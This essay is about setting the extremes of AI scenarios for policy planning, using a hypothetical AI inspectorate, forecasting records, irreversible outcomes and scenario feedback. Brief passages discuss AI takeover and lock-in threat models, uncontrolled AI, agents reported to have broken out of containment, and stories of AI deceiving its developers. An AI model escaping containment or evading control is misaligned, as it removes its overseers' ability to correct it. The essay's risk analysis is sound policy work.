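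This view is mainly about how quickly people put new abilities to use, so impressive results in mathematics don't refute it. Naam gives evidence that real work is messier than benchmarks, which supports the view. The argument is weakest for AI companies, which can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. Patel reports that Anthropic's model Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26 percent in August. If adoption within AI companies is enough to cause a fast takeoff, slow adoption elsewhere might not prevent it.

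Treating AI as an ordinary technology in every scenario would therefore hide the uncertainty that matters most to a regulator with nine-month reviews. Leaving that view out would also be a mistake. Planners could include it by filling the gap in the British set with a scenario in which AI becomes extremely capable but hospitals, schools and courts take twenty years to adopt it.

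## Setting the extremes for AI over the long run

Endpoints for the pace of AI progress are hard to set because it has no agreed unit and no known maximum. Oil planners have a unit, a century of price records and a fair idea of how buyers respond to very high prices, and climate researchers can check an extreme emissions scenario against the coal, oil and gas in the ground. Endpoints for AI can also go out of date within months, some of the outcomes would be permanent, and the people who will decide what happens may read the scenarios.

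Suppose a country is writing a law creating an inspectorate to examine new AI models throughout the 2030s. Its planners want an axis for the pace of AI progress in the decade's fastest year. A pace of 1 means as much progress as in 2025, and a pace of 5 means five times as much (the figures are illustrative).

### Three ways to fix an end

Physical and resource limits look like the most objective way to fix the high end. The ultimate limits, such as the energy of the Sun, are too far away to help. Nearer ones come from the parts of research that AI can't hurry, such as waiting for a training run to finish. Even if AI did everything else instantly, those parts would take as long as before:

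greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of research time that AI can't shorten

If waiting takes up 10 percent of research time, the pace can't rise above 10 times its starting level. At 25 percent the limit is 4 times, and at 5 percent it is 20 times. Nobody knows the true share, and researchers short of chips could reduce it by running smaller experiments. The Government Office for Science says decision-making could also become the slowest step in a highly automated laboratory if AI doesn't learn to produce original insights.

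Projections of chips and data are more exact but still easy to get wrong. The office reports that the performance of leading chip clusters has doubled every 10 months since 2020, and that on this trend they could be up to 20 times as powerful as today's by 2028. But at that rate a 20-fold rise takes 43 months, so counting from June 2026, clusters would reach that level in early 2030.

Inputs are also a poor guide to results. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or partial progress on 372 major mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so a shortage of chips would not have prevented these results. The Centre for Future Generations describes a wider disagreement about AI's limits. Some observers see AI running into limits on data quality, while others see no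 clear ceiling because AI lacks biological constraints such as slow communication.

Planners can also use the range of expert opinion. One of the futures that researchers debate, ten years of progress in six months, implies a pace of 20, while others expect progress nearly to stop. But experts give narrow ranges. The researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people to answer questions about AI in 2027 with ranges they were 90 percent sure were right. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right whatever happened, and people were consistently overconfident across the questions. Planners could take the outermost values that anyone gives, but a larger panel will usually produce a wider axis, and one person with an eccentric view can set the end of it.

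The third way is to find the pace at which the decision would change. Suppose that at the pace of 2025, a model different enough to need a fresh inspection appears every 18 months. A full inspection takes nine months, so inspectors can keep up until the pace reaches twice that of 2025. A shortened inspection of three months works up to six times the 2025 pace. Beyond that, the law would have to forbid each new model until inspectors had cleared the last one. Below 0.3 times the 2025 pace, a new model would appear less than once every five years, and the country could hire outside experts as needed instead of employing permanent staff.

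| Way of fixing the ends | Low end | High end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and resource limits | Near 0 | 4 to 20 | Researchers may find a way round the limit |
| Range of expert opinion | Near 0 | 20 | The whole panel may be wrong together |
| Thresholds where the decision changes | 0.2 | 10 | A new option can create a new threshold |

The thresholds are the best starting point, because the planners can use them to work out how far out the ends need to be even if they don't know the maximum. If the pace could reach 100, they would still choose the same rule as at 10. They can then use limits and expert opinion to check whether a pace of 10 is believable. But somebody may point out that at a pace of 100 inspectors could no longer understand the models at all. If the country could do anything about that, such as building automated inspectors in advance, the planners have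 found another threshold and should move the end outwards.

### How the British endpoints aged

The two British scenario sets both describe 2030, so they show how quickly endpoints can date. This is how each set defined the ends of its capability axis:

| Set | Low end for 2030 | High end for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI improves gradually, only responds to requests under human oversight, and doesn't improve itself | An early form of AGI acts without human input, even in the physical world, improves itself and can set its own goals |
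| June 2026 | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones. It can't drive scientific breakthroughs by itself or keep learning once in use | AI outperforms experts in nearly all mental abilities, learns from its mistakes and produces breakthrough insights |

The Government Office for Science warned in the first set of scenarios that parts of it might soon be out of date. By June 2026 it was describing AI systems that already worked with high autonomy and could plan and complete long tasks, which ruled out the low extreme for 2030 about four years early.

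The office tried to allow for further progress in the second set. It said that the extremes were not absolute limits, and that even the lowest score meant AI substantially more capable than the systems available at the time. It also took advice from outside experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Even so, part of the new low end was out of date after only about sixteen weeks.

OpenAI's 6 October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is intractably hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found that this one uses a "completely new bizarre code". OpenAI told Scientific American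 that nearly every paper in the release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports. Here the AI was less clearly working by itself. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks of collaboration in which Alpöge chose directions and Claude proposed and developed arguments, although Claude had far outpaced Alpöge by the end.

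The Unique Games proof is therefore the better evidence against the claim that AI can't drive breakthroughs by itself. It doesn't refute the rest of the low end. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check the answers, so AI could still struggle with long, open-ended work in other fields. It could also still stop learning once in use. The high end includes breakthrough insights, and AI has reached that part of it in mathematics. A single capability score can't describe a system that is near the top of the scale for mathematics and near the bottom for continual learning. Planners who care about the difference need separate axes, or at least separate sentences that they can revise one at a time.

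The June document already contained some evidence of a faster pace. It reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. An annex gives a doubling time of about seven months for long tasks across many domains. At that slower rate, 4 minutes would have grown to only about 40 minutes over the same period.

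The low end of a capability axis is especially likely to become outdated because knowledge of how to build AI rarely disappears. Once AI has done something, a scenario in which it can't is wrong. Planners can avoid this by describing the low end relative to the date of writing, such as "AI in 2035 is little better than AI today". That remains possible however good AI is when the scenario is written. A ban, a war that stopped chip production or a company's decision to withdraw its models could even reduce the AI capability available to people.

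### Surprises in both directions

Forecasters made the same kind of mistake as the British office. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with computer-checkable answers, Todd had predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. On a programming test, Todd had predicted 23 percent for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year before that.

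Forecasters were most wrong about famous mathematics problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. An OpenAI model did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that a model whose training began on 28 August had resolved more than 100 open problems by 21 September, a pace that surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians.

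By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd traces many of the misses to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one.

We probably shouldn't count every underestimate as separate evidence that forecasters are too cautious. If one trend pushed up scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks, the misses are closer to one surprise than to ten. The trend could also end, and then the same forecasters might all overestimate progress.

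Over a single year, forecasters have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7 percent. That forecast was higher than the score Todd later predicted for 2026. The median forecast was also fairly close on other tests, though it was 20 points too low on Cybench. Older forecasts have a mixed record too. Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. But when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions that 352 AI scientists had made for 32 milestones about six years earlier, it found them "just right" overall.

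Predictions have also sometimes overstated AI's effects. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected the profession of radiology to disappear within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against heavy regulation, quotes Hinton's explanation of why it didn't. AI made scans cheaper to read, so hospitals did more of them. Hinton had also based his forecast on a former student who only read scans, whereas most radiologists do other work too. The number of radiologists may grow by about 26 percent over the coming decades.

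Hinton was largely right that computers would learn to read scans, but wrong about how hospitals would respond. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania similarly accepts that people who expected AI to improve quickly were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd finds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

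Planners should therefore raise the high end for what AI can do, especially where a computer can check the answers, and start even the slowest scenario from what AI has already done. They should keep a low end in which progress nearly stops soon. An axis for jobs or growth also needs a low end where AI is extremely capable but little changes for decades. If planners moved every endpoint up after a year like 2026, they would lose the scenarios that guard against overestimating AI's progress or effects.

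Benchmark scores make poor endpoints in either case. FrontierMath scores can't go above 100 percent, so a scenario in which AI scores 99 percent in 2040 gives readers almost no information about how that AI differs from AI in September 2026.

### Outcomes that nobody can undo

People can recover from most bad outcomes, but not from human extinction or from lock-in, where one set of institutions or values lasts indefinitely because nobody can change it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that such outcomes deserve far more weight than their immediate harm suggests, because they also prevent everything that could have followed. Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020) and adds that humanity can't learn from them by trial and error.

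Suppose a war would do a country 50 units of harm a year for 20 years, or 1,000 in total. A slightly worse system of government that lasted 10,000 years would do only 5 units of harm a year, but 50,000 in total. If the two were equally likely, the worse government would matter fifty times as much.

That result depends on how we value the future. If we discount future losses by 3 percent a year, as governments often do for ordinary projects, the loss from the war totals about 744 and the permanent loss only about 167. Ord and Bostrom reject discounting people's welfare merely because they live later. That seems right for a person's suffering, but it doesn't settle how long the future will be.

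The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that the value of reducing extinction risk now depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the chance of extinction in every century is one in six, Ord's estimate of the existential risk over the next hundred years. The expected value of the future is then 5*v*. Removing all the risk from this century but not from later ones would raise it to 6*v*, a gain of only one century's value. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 after this century, removing it now would gain about 1,667*v*. Giving permanent outcomes enormous weight therefore requires a reason to expect later centuries to be much safer. Ord's reason is that humanity either brings such high risks under control or does not survive them for long.

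AI could also make lock-in more feasible than it was for earlier regimes, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Past rulers died, their successors changed their minds and their soldiers sometimes rebelled. An institution run by AGI could keep many copies of a detailed record of its values, compare them to correct errors, and reset any AI system that had drifted from the original, and it would not need human soldiers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if no outside power could defeat it. Their argument is about feasibility, and it assumes that the AI reliably follows its instructions and that the institution has no serious rival. Planners can ask how likely each condition is.

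Critics object that this way of counting lets tiny probabilities determine every decision. Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average, so a project with almost no chance of success could outrank one that would certainly save a million people. The objection is serious, but planners have reason to consider extinction from AI without relying on such small probabilities. Ord puts the existential risk from uncontrolled AI at about 10 percent over a century. Even a tenth of that, 1 percent, is well above many risks that governments already prepare for. Planners can set a minimum probability, as the designers of the climate scenarios did, and can also report permanent losses separately from ordinary losses.

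Another objection, that planners can do little now about the year 3000, is mostly true of detailed plans. But a government can ask who could reverse each policy, and how. It could give emergency powers over AI an expiry date, or refuse to let one agency control both the most advanced models and the inspectors. These measures are cheap and have benefits within a few years, so the case for them doesn't depend on estimates of the distant future.

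Extinction is useless as a scenario for comparing plans because every plan has the same result once everyone is dead, so the scenario should stop while people can still act. For the inspectorate, the high end could be a year in which models improve faster than anyone can examine them and a company asks permission to let models design their successors. The planners can then compare laws by what each would allow the inspectors to do.

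### Good extremes

A set with only bad extremes leaves out a different risk, that a plan can prevent every disaster and still give up something valuable forever. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might prevent lock-in by AI, but it could also leave people with diseases they might otherwise have cured. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe for this reason.

Good outcomes can last too. The eradication of smallpox has saved lives every year since 1980. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use "existential hope" for the chance of a much larger gain, an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future.

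People find good futures harder to picture than bad ones. In the public discussions that the Government Office for Science commissioned for its first set of scenarios, participants found risks tangible and easy to imagine, but the main opportunities harder to grasp and value. Planners therefore have to make a good extreme as specific as a bad one. One good extreme for the inspectorate tests the law as severely as a disaster would. In it, AI designs treatments for most cancers in 2034, but three hundred of them wait for approval because inspectors must first clear each model that helped design them.

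A good extreme shouldn't include a final answer to how everyone should live. If people had locked in the values of 1800, they would have kept slavery, and we may be making mistakes that later generations would want to correct. A good extreme can leave people safe, prosperous and still able to change their institutions.

### When the subjects read the scenarios

The course of AI may depend on what a few dozen people in companies and governments expect, and some of them read scenarios, so a scenario could affect the developments it describes. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, published the month before.

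A scenario can make its own events less likely. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The film was at most one of many influences on that decision, but it shows how an extreme scenario can reach someone with the power to prevent it.

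A scenario can also encourage what it describes. Suppose racing to build advanced AI is worth 0 to a government whatever its rival does. Restraint is worth 10 if the rival also holds back and −20 if the rival races. If the government puts the chance that its rival will race at *q*, then

expected value of restraint = 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*

so it holds back only if *q* is below one third. A vivid story about a race could raise *q* from 25 to 40 percent and persuade the government to race, even if the authors wrote it as a warning. If the rival expected this, it would have more reason to race as well.

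Language models learn from published text, so stories about AI systems that deceive their developers might also influence the models. Citizens and smaller countries need scenarios too, so keeping them all secret would be a poor response. Authors can show where the people in a bad scenario could have acted differently, and pair a story about a race with an equally detailed one about how two rivals verified each other's restraint. The Government Office for Science asks its readers to consider whether their own proposals would make a scenario more likely, and authors could ask the same about publishing one.

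If people heed a warning and prevent what it predicted, the warning will look wrong later, just as an election forecast can look wrong because it changed how people voted. Authors who want their scenarios tested fairly should write down what they expect to happen if nobody responds, and which early events would show whether their reasoning was sound.

### Setting and revising two endpoints

The inspectorate's planners can now set both ends of their axis. They first define it as the pace of AI progress in the fastest year of the 2030s compared with 2025. To measure that pace, they choose the length of software tasks that AI can complete and a yearly estimate by outside researchers, since either alone could mislead them.

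They then list the options for the law and work out where each stops being best. The thresholds are 0.3, 2 and 6, so they provisionally put the ends at 0.2 and 10. To check the high end, they write down the steps by which the pace could reach 10 and rate how surprising each would be. AI would have to do nearly all the research, and waiting for experiments could take up no more than a tenth of the time. To check the low end, they suppose that chip supplies collapse, investors leave and no new method appears. If either story contains a step nobody can believe, they move that end inwards, but they record any threshold they can no longer test.

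Next they look for permanent outcomes. The fast scenario could end with AI that nobody can control, so they stop the story at the last decision that inspectors could influence. They also write a second fast version, in which progress brings the cancer treatments. The slow scenario has two versions too, one with a long chip shortage and one in which people use existing AI safely and well.

Finally, the planners decide in advance what would make them revise the axis. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, explains why they shouldn't leave this until later. Twenty years ago, many computer scientists said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson describes people responding by naming a new achievement that would change their minds. The planners write these triggers into the scenario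 document and have an outside panel check them every six months.

| Trigger | What the planners must do |
|---|---|
| AI does something that the slow scenario says it can't | Rewrite the slow story from the new starting point within a month |
| Both measures put the current pace above 5 | Look for options and thresholds beyond 10 |
| Both measures stay below 0.5 for two years | Develop the slow scenario further and reconsider the cost of permanent staff |
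| An effect expected by a certain date doesn't appear | Lower the expected effect without automatically lowering the pace |
| Someone proposes a new kind of inspection | Recalculate every threshold |

If the planners had written a slow scenario in June 2026 that repeated the British low end, the October release would have set off the first trigger. They would then have had to begin the story with AI that proves major theorems by itself. They could still have kept 0.2 as the low end, because progress could nearly stop in the 2030s even after major advances in 2026.

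Suppose that in 2029 new evidence makes a pace of 30 believable, and the planners test the law again at that pace. If forbidding each new model until inspectors clear the last one still works best, they can move the endpoint without changing the law. If the queue of waiting models would instead grow so long that companies would move abroad, the planners have a new threshold and need another option, such as a treaty under which several countries share one queue.
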